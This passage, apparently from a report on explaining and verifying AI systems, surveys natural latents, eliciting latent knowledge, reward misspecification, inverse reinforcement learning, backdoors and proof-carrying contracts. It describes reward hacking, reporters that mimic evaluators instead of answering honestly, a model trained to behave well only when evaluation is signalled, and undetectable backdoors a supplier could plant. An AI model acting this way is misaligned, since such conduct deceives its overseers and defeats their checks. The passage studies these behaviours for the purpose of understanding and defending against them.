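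The same ambiguity arises between computer programs. Suppose two programs calculate what an applicant has left each month from an income of $4,000, taxes of $1,000 and debt payments of $1,400. One subtracts taxes to get take-home pay of $3,000, then subtracts the debt payments. The other adds taxes and debt payments to get total obligations of $2,400, then subtracts those from income. Both get $1,600, and they will give the same result as each other for every other applicant. Yet one uses the concept of take-home pay and the other uses total obligations, and neither number can be calculated from the other alone.

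A regulator with black-box access to the programs can observe only their behavior, like Quine's linguist. The programs' developers have more evidence because they can look for an internal value of $3,000 or $2,400. Examining internal values also helps with neural networks, though several of them may track the same human concept in all the available data.

People communicate despite Quine's problem. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, and in *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) infer from this that babies have ruled out most possible meanings before they hear the word. Wentworth and Lorell ask what would guarantee that a concept can be translated between two agents that think differently.

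### The natural latent conditions

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain the data but that does not appear in the data. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, study an applicant's bank statements from the first half of the year, X₁, and from the second half, X₂. They make the same predictions about the statements but may use different latent variables to explain the connection between the two halves. Alice's variable can be translated into Bob's terms if it is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows Bob's variable can calculate Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain of this, whatever variable Bob uses, exactly when her variable Λ meets two conditions.

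- *Mediation:* once Λ is known, neither observation gives any further information about the other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy:* each observation is enough to determine Λ on its own, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A natural latent is a variable that can be learned from either of two parts of a system and that, once known, leaves neither part with anything more to reveal about the other. The blog post *Natural Latents: The Concepts* illustrates the idea with two drawings. Alice draws random green and purple lines and sends Bob a copy with only the green ones. Bob then adds his own random purple lines. The green lines are visible in either picture, and once you know them, the purple lines in one picture reveal nothing about those in the other. A physical example is the temperature of a gas in a sealed container. You can learn the temperature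 from any sizeable portion of the gas, and portions that are far enough apart have nothing else in common.

The conditions are sufficient because Bob's variable must also satisfy mediation, so all the information that the two observations share has to pass through it. If Alice's variable can be read from either observation alone, it is part of this shared information, and Bob's variable must therefore determine it. Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use the first observation itself as his latent variable, which trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so her variable must be readable from the first observation alone. The same reasoning applies to the second.

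Real concepts will rarely meet these conditions exactly, but a close approximation gives an approximate guarantee. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin flip has one bit. For two observations, the bound is

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

The left side is the uncertainty about Alice's variable that remains once you know Bob's. On the right, ε_med measures the part of the connection between the observations that Bob's variable does not explain, and ε_red is the uncertainty about Alice's variable after seeing only one observation.

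Wentworth and Lorell give the example of someone who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then flips it 1,000 more times. Unless the coin is almost fair, both batches will have the same majority side. On average, seeing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The coin's bias fully explains the connection between the batches, so ε_med is zero. Anyone who knows the bias therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, compared with one bit at the start.

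### How far the guarantee reaches

When the theorem is applied to translating a machine's concept into human terms, the machine is Alice and people are Bob. The theorem then requires human concepts to explain the whole connection between the two observations. The officer's four words in the loan example do not meet this requirement, because they do not explain why the same applicants run short before payday in both halves of the year. "Stretched" can be read from either half, but the officer's old concepts do not determine it.

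The bound can also be used in reverse. If a machine's concept can be read from each half of the data, but people cannot work it out from their own concepts, then the human concepts must be missing some connection in the data. Researchers can look for that connection even before they know what the machine's concept is.

The theorem also assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the observations in question, though they may disagree about others. Brunnermeier is concerned with agents that predict better than people do. Where their predictions are better, the theorem leaves open whether translation is possible.

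Many patterns have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be calculated from either of two observations and explains everything they have in common. In the mortgage network, for example, the effect of unemployment varies with credit score, so any variable for the combined effect depends on both the economy and the borrower and can't be calculated from data about only one of them.

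Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends the approach to whole systems of concepts. *Condensation*, a 2025 blog post, explains it with an information desk where clerks answer questions from notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of a visitor's questions. To keep the piles small, the clerks should put material that several answers share in its own notebook. Eisenstat proved that any two systems close to the ideal arrangement contain approximately corresponding concepts. The theory also allows new concepts that nobody could define in terms of the old ones.

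The ideal is not always achievable, even approximately, and the theory ignores the cost of computation. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, a 2026 post, finds that the theory works best when a few observations are enough to pin down a hidden variable. In its example, 36 points on a plane fall into four clusters, and a single point gives a fairly good idea of where its cluster lies. The theory is less promising for a network that combines weak evidence from hundreds of inputs.

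Agents may also come to share concepts by comparing classes in their data. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) proves that a learner can recover the concepts behind its data if the data include sufficiently diverse classes. If the classes are less diverse, the learner may still identify some of the concepts by comparing some of the classes.

None of these results shows how often trained networks meet the conditions. Wentworth and Lorell note that networks contain many features people can recognize, and that different networks tend to develop similar internal representations. They conclude that concepts converge by default, at least to a large extent. They also argue that convergence is to be expected because a system with limited capacity has to discard detail, and a natural latent is the smallest summary that still explains the connection between the observations. But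 researchers more easily recognize features they already have words for, so the number of recognizable features is weak evidence of how many others there are.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

People would have less need to translate a system's concepts if they could ask it questions in their own words and trust the answers. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu introduced the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge", which is how to train a system to report honestly what it knows, including facts its questioners cannot observe.

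Suppose a bank trains a system to classify payslips as genuine or forged, and its fraud team labels every payslip in the training data correctly. Training could produce a reporter that translates what the system has inferred about a payslip into an answer, or one that predicts what the fraud team would conclude. Both would give correct answers throughout training. They would differ only on a forgery good enough to fool the fraud team, which the first would classify as forged and the second as genuine.

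Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, analyze this problem mathematically. They represent the world as a set of variables linked by cause and effect. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if the system considers no other value more probable, given what it observes:

Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | observations) for every possible value ŷ.

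Honest answers can be false. For example, a football referee whose linesmen are right 99 percent of the time will sometimes honestly make the wrong call. But Friedl and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, a system that is capable enough and has enough information will give true answers whenever it is honest. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a good way to train honesty.

Their impossibility theorem shows why it may fail. It concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. If the training method does not favor any of the systems that perform optimally in training over the others, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and they follow a pattern that a system can learn, every optimal system simulates the evaluator, because repeating the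 mistakes earns more reward than correcting them.

The theorem assumes that the system and its developers share the same variables, that every question refers unambiguously to one of them, and that the system is never wrong about what it observes. This sets aside ontology mismatch, in which two agents divide the world into different categories. The bank could therefore face the problem even if its system used the same concepts as its fraud team. With an ontology mismatch, it may also be unclear what an honest answer would be. If a lender asks whether an applicant is "reliable" and nothing in the network corresponds to reliability, the network has no belief about it to report.

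The theorem shows that a dishonest reporter is possible, not that it is likely. Actual training methods may well favor some solutions over others, and nobody knows in general whether simulating the evaluator is easier to learn than reporting directly. The result also covers only methods that depend on the system's behavior. Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers could also use interpretability tools to give feedback on what happens inside the system.

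This work gives a clearer reason for Brunnermeier's doubts about the revelation principle. Economists usually take an agent's goals as given and design rewards that make honesty worthwhile. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, your best bid is what the object is worth to you, because the winner receives it. Training instead shapes the AI's goals, and has to make the AI honest in later conversations where no reward depends on its answer.

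### New words for machine concepts

If part of the problem is vocabulary, people could invent new words, as Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue they should in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They accept that existing words may be enough to describe any concept, but note that the description could be very long. If English had no word for "house", people could still describe one every time, but they could not form words such as "houseboat" and "courthouse". Reusing a familiar word is also risky, because researchers who call a pattern in a network "sentiment" may overlook how it differs from what people mean by sentiment.

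One method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary, represented, like its other words, by a list of numbers. Training uses pairs of responses in which one is better than the other in the quality the word is meant to express. It changes only the new word's numbers, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

In two experiments, Google's Gemma model learned new words for human concepts. In the first, its responses to the test instructions never met the required length of several hundred words, but they did so much more often when the prompt included a new word for ensuring length. In the second, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It favored 5 and 7 so strongly that 100 attempts gave it only about a 20 percent chance of finding the right number, whereas random guessing would have given it a 69 percent chance after ten. A new word for diversity made its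 guesses much more varied.

Only the third experiment was an attempt to convey a machine's concept to people. Gemma scored its own responses, and the researchers trained a word for "good" on the differences between its highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma wrote in rich, effusive language when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense, but when asked for one that was extremely not "good", it refused, as though the recipe were dangerous. This suggested that Gemma gives refusals low scores. On average, it rated the extremely "good" responses 3.8 out of 5 and the extremely not "good" ones 3.2.

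This is a small step towards translation. The word influenced Gemma's output in the intended direction, but the researchers did not test whether people who had seen examples could predict Gemma's scores for new responses. The word also stood for an observable pattern in Gemma's scores, not a concept hidden inside the network. The loan officer would need a word like "stretched", which a person can apply to new files without running the network.

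Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people in more fields, while Wentworth and Lorell emphasize that the two sets of concepts converge. Both could be right if machines share most human concepts about familiar things and develop their own where they outperform people. This would be a problem for delegation, because institutions gain most from delegating decisions that machines make better than people, and in those decisions machines would be using concepts of their own.

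### Detecting a missing concept

Before people can name a new concept, they have to notice that their present ones are inadequate. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, look for contradictions among familiar concepts. They imagine a traveler who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance from the North and South Poles. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other. But when the traveler dives into the ocean, he gets closer to both at once, which he cannot explain without the concept of depth.

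Their test compares the signs of three relationships. Let Z₁₂ be the similarity between two known concepts, and let S₁₃ and S₂₃ be their similarities to a feature found inside a network. The three are "frustrated" if

sign(Z₁₂) ≠ sign(S₁₃ × S₂₃).

In the example, the two distances are negatively related to each other, and each is negatively related to depth. Multiplying the signs of the two relationships with depth gives a positive, which does not match the negative relationship between the distances. The similarity measure gives more weight to differences that affect the network's decision.

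A test of the idea on 600 artificial datasets compared an unrestricted network with a model that had to base its predictions on the known concepts. The restricted model was less accurate when a missing concept contradicted the known ones than when it reinforced them. The unrestricted network did about equally well in both cases, so the contradiction had not made the task itself harder. The measure of frustration detected the contradictions, but an ordinary geometric measure of similarity did not do so reliably.

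Parisini and colleagues then tested the method on real data, including 28,000 news headlines labeled as sarcastic or not. Positive and negative sentiment were opposed to each other, but emotional intensity was associated with both. Leaving intensity out of the model's concepts produced frustration between the other two, and adding it reduced the frustration. The same happened when a model classified photographs of gulls and terns. Both results were only just statistically significant (p = 0.0488). The researchers had also chosen the missing concept in advance, so they showed that the method can detect that a concept is missing, but not that it can help people identify it.

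The method would probably miss the gap in the loan officer's vocabulary. "Stretched" applicants make up exactly half of the salaried, half of the self-employed, half of those with low debts and half of those with high debts. This missing concept is unrelated to the ones the officer already has, so it does not produce a contradiction.

### What only measurement can settle

Proofs can establish which conditions guarantee a translation and which training methods cannot guarantee honesty. A lender cannot learn from these proofs whether its own network meets those conditions, how long a usable description of the network's decision rule would be, or how much practice its staff would need to learn a new concept, because the answers depend on the particular network and staff.

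The lender could first test whether its officers can learn the network's concept from examples. It could show them files from the network's two groups, let them study the transactions, and ask them to sort 100 new files. Officers who had learned nothing would get about 50 right. If they got 90 right, they would have learned most of the concept, even if they could not yet put it into words. Chess grandmasters have learned some concepts from a chess program in a similar way. But a score of 50 would not show that the officers could not learn the concept, because better examples or a better teacher might have succeeded.

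## Theory of why objectives resist full specification and outside verification

Loan officers who learned every concept in the lender's network might still not know its objective. An officer can know which applicants are "stretched" without knowing how the network will treat them after house prices fall. Brunnermeier argues that developers cannot fully specify such a system's objective and that outsiders cannot verify it. Theoretical results support weaker versions of both claims, but most of these results hold even when everyone shares the same concepts, and several are older than modern AI.

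### Contracts with gaps

In theory, a principal could align an agent perfectly with a contract that set the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. Economists call this a complete contingent contract, and have long accepted that people can rarely write one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side expects delivery if a hurricane wipes out the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten, even though the promise looks complete without these exceptions.

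Many gaps in contracts arise because the parties did not think of a situation, or because another clause would cost more to write than it is worth. Others arise even when both parties know exactly what they want, because a court can enforce only what it can establish. Economists therefore distinguish between what the parties can observe and what a third party can verify. Suppose a bank promises a broker a bonus for treating borrowers courteously. Both may know that the broker was rude, but without a record a judge cannot determine who is telling the truth, so the clause is worth little. LaCroix lists this non-verifiability as an information problem separate from hidden action and hidden type.

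Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare such contracts with an AI system's reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Developers also overlook situations, or leave them out to save effort. And just as courts can't verify some contract clauses, developers have no known technique for teaching some goals. For example, they can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but would struggle to reward it for accommodating other drivers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". In one case, OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. The system learned to circle targets that gave points, and never finished the race.

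People cope better than AI systems with gaps in their instructions. If a contract pays a worker for each box moved across a room but doesn't mention a vase in the way, the worker will still walk around the vase, for fear of having to pay for it, losing future work or feeling ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect that any robust solution to gaps in an AI's objectives will have to draw on the laws and customs that fill the gaps in human contracts. Language models trained on human writing now contain much of this knowledge, and most would correctly answer that a mover should avoid the vase. But answering correctly about a norm doesn't guarantee that a system will follow it when it acts.

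Even a perfect reward function would not guarantee that an AI system pursues the intended objective. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, that a system trained to maximize a reward often does not pursue it once deployed, especially if conditions differ from those in training.

### When a higher score means a worse result

Measurement makes incomplete contracts worse when an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, which explains why paying teachers a fixed salary may be better than paying them by their students' test scores. Teachers paid by scores would spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure.

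The same thing can happen with an AI system. Suppose a lender uses one to call borrowers who have missed a payment. The lender cares about how much they repay in total, but cannot wait years for the answer, so it trains the system on a proxy: the money collected within a month. If the system makes c calls a week to each borrower, the proxy, in thousands of dollars, is

P = 40 + 10c.

But borrowers who get too many calls stop answering or go bankrupt, so later repayments are only

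L = 100 − 3c².

The true goal is the sum, V = P + L = 140 + 10c − 3c².

| Calls per week | Collected within a month (proxy) | Repaid later | Total (true goal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| 1 | 50 | 97 | 147 |
| 2 | 60 | 88 | 148 |
| 3 | 70 | 73 | 143 |
| 4 | 80 | 52 | 132 |
| 5 | 90 | 25 | 115 |

If the system may call up to five times a week, it maximizes the proxy by calling five times. The lender then collects $90,000 in the first month but only $115,000 in total, which is $25,000 less than if the system had never called anyone. A cautious trial limited to two calls a week might not reveal the danger, because the proxy and the true goal both rise over that range.

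Holmström and Milgrom's remedy is to weaken the incentive on the measurable task. The lender could cap calls at two a week, but to choose the right cap it needs some idea of later repayments, which it cannot yet measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest rewarding a system for broader results as well. For instance, a system that labels photographs on a social network might also lose reward when the network gets bad publicity, which would penalize offensive labels that nobody thought to prohibit. The lender could similarly include complaints from borrowers, though these broader measures are still only better proxies. Developers can also plan to revise the reward as results come in, or design systems that stay uncertain about their objective and learn from human corrections.

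The problem in this example fits in two short formulas, so it doesn't depend on non-explainability, but non-explainability makes it harder to notice in time. A manager who read a rule to call every late borrower five times a week might object immediately. If the manager saw only a network's weights and its excellent first-month results, they would have no reason to object.

### Many objectives for the same behavior

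A principal who cannot write down an objective in advance could try to infer it from what the system does. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that many reward functions are consistent with an agent's behavior, even if the agent behaves optimally. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes every behavior optimal. They proposed rules of thumb for choosing among the candidates, such as preferring the reward that makes the observed behavior most clearly better than the alternatives.

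Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the problem gets much worse if we can't assume the agent acts rationally. They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behavior. An observer who sees only the behavior has to infer both.

Suppose a system can offer either a safe loan or a risky one, and always offers the safe one. At least three accounts fit:

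- It gets a reward of 1 for the safe loan and 0 for the risky one, and chooses the highest reward.
- It gets −1 for the safe loan and 0 for the risky one, and chooses the lowest reward.
- It gets no reward for either, and offers the safe loan out of habit.

More observations will not separate the rational system from the perfectly anti-rational one. If a third loan comes along that is worth 2 to the rational system, it will switch to that loan. The same loan is worth −2 to the anti-rational system, which will switch as well. In general, let −p be the planner that treats every reward the way p treats its negative. Then

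(−p)(−R) = p(R),

so the two pairs produce the same behavior in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that for any behavior and any reward function at all, some planner connects them.

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward, and find that choosing the shortest program does not help. Reversing two signs adds almost nothing to the program, so the anti-rational account is about as simple as the rational one. Accounts like the one based on habit are among the simplest of all. A realistic account of a person has to be longer because it must describe that person's particular biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the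 effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument that a realistic account must be longer is informal, since nobody has formally defined a realistic account.

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about human preferences, but the mathematics applies equally to machines. The reversed signs are harmless to a lender that only wants to know what its current system will do, because both accounts predict the same decisions. They become dangerous if someone uses the inferred reward to train another system. A successor that competently maximized the anti-rational system's reward would choose the risky loan every time.

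### Which assumptions and observations help

People constantly infer one another's goals, and they often agree on what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about human wants and rationality that they could not have learned from observation alone. Making similar assumptions about an AI system narrows the range of goals it might have, but how reliable the conclusions are depends on the assumptions.

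A common assumption is that the agent is noisily rational, meaning that it usually chooses the best option and makes large mistakes less often than small ones. In a standard version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. If a system chooses loan A 70 percent of the time, B 20 percent and C 10 percent, then A's reward exceeds B's by ln(70/20) ≈ 1.25, and B's exceeds C's by ln(20/10) ≈ 0.69. A system that always made the best choice would pick A every time, so its choices wouldn't show how B compares with C. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that noisily rational behavior reveals how the agent ranks all its possible policies, whereas optimal behavior usually reveals only which are best.

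The guarantee holds only while the environment stays the same. Suppose one system values a repaid loan at 1 and a default at 0. Another values repayment at 0 and default at 9, because the lender can then seize the borrower's house. If 10 percent of borrowers default, a loan is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 to the first system and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 to the second. If both value a refusal at 0.85, they behave identically, down to the frequency of their mistakes. If the default rate rises to 20 percent, a loan is worth 0.8 to the first system, which now favors refusal, and 1.8 to the second, which favors lending even more strongly than before. Skalse and Abate prove that even a slight change in how actions lead to outcomes can remove the guarantee, so two rewards that explained the same behavior before the change may rank policies in opposite ways after it.

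The lender could distinguish these two systems by giving them simulated applicants with a 20 percent default rate. Observing an agent in several environments reduces the ambiguity about its objective. Audits of models with planted objectives test how well investigators can find them in practice. But the lender has to think of varying the default rate, and the system has to respond to simulated applicants as it would to real ones.

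An agent's choices also depend on its beliefs, so if its goal is known, its choices can reveal what it believes. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that uses the points at which an agent switches from one choice to another. For example, a system might choose between two medical treatments, where a hidden condition determines which one works. Experimenters set the probability of that condition, tell the system, and raise the probability until it switches treatments. At that point, the system must consider both treatments equally good, which gives an equation for how effective it believes they are. Repeating this with many interventions reveals its model of cause and effect, provided it responds well to all of them. But Levine notes that without further assumptions, nobody can recover both the goal and the beliefs from behavior, because different combinations of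 the two can produce the same choices.

Even a known goal does not determine what a system will do in new conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, construct two models of the same patients that agree on every effect of treatments 0 and 1 observed so far. A second drug then fixes every patient's blood pressure at one level. Under one model, treatment 1 succeeds for 80 percent of patients and treatment 0 for 20 percent. Under the other, treatment 1 succeeds for 40 percent and treatment 0 for 80 percent. An observer who did not know which model the system had learned could not predict which treatment it would choose. Bellot and colleagues also show when past behavior is enough to rule out some decisions, which is more likely if the new conditions were already common in the data.

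These results assume a known list of possible goals, or at least a known way to write them down, which is more reasonable for animals than for language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a 2025 paper on testing lie detectors for language models, notes that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are good guesses at an animal's goals in most situations, whereas researchers are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs. It adds that there may be no fact about which of several equally good descriptions is right, as Quine thought was true of translation. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds that methods based on behavior and methods based on a network's internals both assume that researchers can list and specify the possible goals. The missing concepts in Brunnermeier's argument add a further problem. If the lender's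 list contains only goals that people can express, and the system's objective depends on categories they cannot, even perfect evidence would lead the lender to the wrong goal.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

An outsider could try to verify a specific claim, such as that a lending system never approves more than $1 million, instead of discovering the system's objective. Rice's theorem seems to be an obstacle to this. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes it as a generalization of Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

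To see why, suppose someone had a checker that could always determine whether a lending program would ever approve more than $1 million. Take any other program, Q, and write a lending program that first runs Q and, if Q stops, approves a loan of $2 million. This lending program exceeds the limit if and only if Q stops. The checker could therefore determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

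The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but it allows proofs about particular ones. Anyone can verify that the written lending rule described earlier never approves an applicant with a credit score below 680. A network such as the mortgage network is also a restricted kind of program, because it performs a fixed number of calculations and then stops. On a real computer its inputs can take only finitely many values, so a checker could in principle try every combination, but there are far too many to try in practice.

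Developers can also choose designs that are easy to verify. If a final line of code rejects every loan above $1 million, the limit holds whatever the network computes. A checker can also be useful if it returns "unknown" for difficult programs, which developers can then rewrite. Theorems of this kind rule out a universal method of verification, but Brcic and Yampolskiy's conclusion that they deny complete guarantees of security is too broad to apply to every system. The theorem is more relevant to AI agents that write and run their own programs, because those programs can take almost any form.

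### What 3,000 clean tests establish

If a proof is too expensive, the lender can test. Suppose its system handles 3,000 test applications without a single serious error. If the true failure rate is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)^3000.

A system with a failure rate of about 0.1 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing all 3,000 trials, and a system with a higher rate has a smaller chance. If the system passes them all, the lender can therefore put the upper limit on its failure rate at 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials, so lowering it to one in a million would take about three million clean trials. For a lender with a million applications a year, 3,000 clean trials still allow for up to 1,000 errors a year.

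The calculation doesn't require translating the decision rule into human terms, and it works equally well for a neural network, a written rule or a loan officer. But it assumes that future applications come from the same population as the tests, and that someone can recognize an error. Suppose that 1 percent of next year's applicants are of a type missing from the tests, such as borrowers whose houses have lost half their value, and that the system gets all of them wrong. The failure rate will then be at least 1 percent, ten times the calculated limit.

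Another exception arises if the system responds differently when its input suggests a test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that good behavior in a finite set of tests then cannot show whether a system always behaves well or does so only when tested. Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply fully when the prompt explicitly signaled an evaluation. It behaved less consistently when the prompt only implied one. This shows that ordinary training can produce such a model, but not how often it does so by accident. Santos-Grueiro still considers tests valuable for finding failures and for limiting how often they occur under the tested conditions.

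### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Rare inputs are a particular concern when the developer may be dishonest. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company builds in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by slightly changing the application, such as by altering the last digits of the requested amount. It secretly sells these changes to applicants. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on ordinary applications, but will almost never come across an altered one by chance.

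Goldwasser and colleagues' main theorem is that a supplier can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody with only black-box access and no secret key can feasibly find a single input on which the altered classifier and the original differ. The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning signatures that others can check but not forge. For two simple types of network, they prove a stronger result, in which even an inspector with all the weights and training data cannot tell whether there is a backdoor. This result assumes that no efficient program can solve certain mathematical problems, including some about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies such backdoors in networks with many layers.

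The bank might avoid the problem by verifying the training process instead of the finished classifier. It could supply the random numbers for training and require a mathematical proof that the company had followed the agreed procedure. This would work only if the bank knew which procedure it wanted, and many customers hire a supplier for its expertise in choosing one as well as for its computers.

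Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) later proved, in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor, or limit its damage, without detecting it. Their methods need only black-box access, but they require the correct answers to have a suitable mathematical structure, and it is unclear whether the correct answers in lending do.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on some of its training examples. The backdoor works only if training teaches the model which inputs are triggers, so a defender with the same number of labeled examples can learn this too by repeating the training. In tests on four language models, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked. But the defender must first obtain examples of the triggers, and the result does not cover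 attackers who tamper with the weights or with the randomness in training. The result therefore narrows the 2022 theorem's practical reach but does not contradict it.

The theorem shows that outside verification can fail without asymmetric understanding. The company could explain its backdoor to the bank in a sentence, so this is ordinary asymmetric information. The bank's usual remedy, an audit, fails because of the mathematics of secret keys, and would fail even if the bank understood every concept the network used. None of this suggests that honest training produces undetectable backdoors.

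### Proofs that nobody has to understand first

Mathematics offers the clearest cases of verifying a result without explaining in human terms how it was found. A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program then checks each step mechanically, however much ingenuity it took to find the proof.

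Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026) reports that OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error. About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Mathematicians will need far longer to understand these papers than a computer needs to check the code. Dan Kagan-Kans describes another example in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). On October 26, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem; the other half,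 the "mass gap", was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, but the computer check did not depend on their understanding it.

People still have to understand what a proof establishes. Levine imagines a tool for proving inequalities that returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. Similarly, a lender could want a proof that no customer can borrow more than $1 million, but get a formal statement that limits only the size of each loan. The proof would be valid even if the system gave one customer three loans of $500,000. With a machine-checked proof, no one has to translate the reasoning, but someone must still translate between the formal statement and what people want. This is usually a much smaller task, since a statement of a few lines may have a proof of many thousands.

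### Proof-carrying contracts

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the same idea to the actions of AI agents. The parties write a formal contract with conditions that must hold at all times. Each time the agent uses a tool, for instance to make a payment, it must first supply a proof that the action will keep to the contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and performs the action only if the proof is valid. The agent has no other way to reach what the contract protects.

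In one example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. The Airlock holds a €300 fee until the work is done.

The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests one, and the hotel gets a 5, so the agent books a different hotel, rated 8, for the first night at €900. Later it reads a fraudulent email and tries to send the passport to the address in it. The Airlock blocks this too, without detecting either the fraud or the agent's conflict of interest. It also withholds the fee until the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa.

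Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold for every agent, including a malicious one, because the Airlock never relies on the agent's reasoning or intentions. The family must still trust the proof checker, the rest of the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does. If the booking tool can charge a fee missing from its description, the family could overspend its budget even with a valid proof.

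Contracts with AI agents also have the gaps found in ordinary contracts. No formula can establish whether a hotel suits a family, so the parties agree in advance on an AI model that will rate hotels from photographs and reviews, and they treat its ratings as final. A third party can verify these ratings, but they are only a proxy for suitability, and an agent might learn to choose hotels with flattering photographs. The designers acknowledge that enforcement cannot fix a contract that fails to express what the parties want.

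### Why a certified action does not certify the objective

Suppose two agents book the same hotel, rated 8, for €900. One was looking for the best hotel for the family, and the other for the highest commission among hotels rated at least 7. The same proof shows that both bookings comply with the contract, since it refers only to the rating, the price and the contract. The family can't learn from it why the agent chose the hotel or what the agent would do under a looser contract. Similarly, a computer-checked proof of a theorem is equally valid whether the system that found it was built to help mathematicians or to impress investors.

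A certificate for an objective would have to cover the system's choices in every relevant situation, including ones that have not arisen. Someone would first have to state the desired objective formally, which brings back the problem of incomplete contracts. Certifying it would also require a reliable model of how decisions lead to results. A lender might prove that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score, whatever the other inputs, because this depends only on the scoring network's calculations. It could not prove in the same way that its lending leaves borrowers better off, because that depends on jobs, house prices and how borrowers behave.

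Limits on actions may be enough for many purposes. The family can tolerate an agent that prefers commissions as long as every hotel it is allowed to book is acceptable. But tight limits reduce the benefit of delegating to a system that finds options people would not have considered. To loosen them safely, the family would need to know more about how the agent chooses among the actions the contract allows.

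## Experiments in teaching people what game-playing AI knows

The best chess and Go programs play far better than any person, and researchers can score a person's move by comparing it with the program's choice. This makes games a good way to test whether people can learn a machine's concepts from examples, as the loan officers would have to do with "stretched" applicants.

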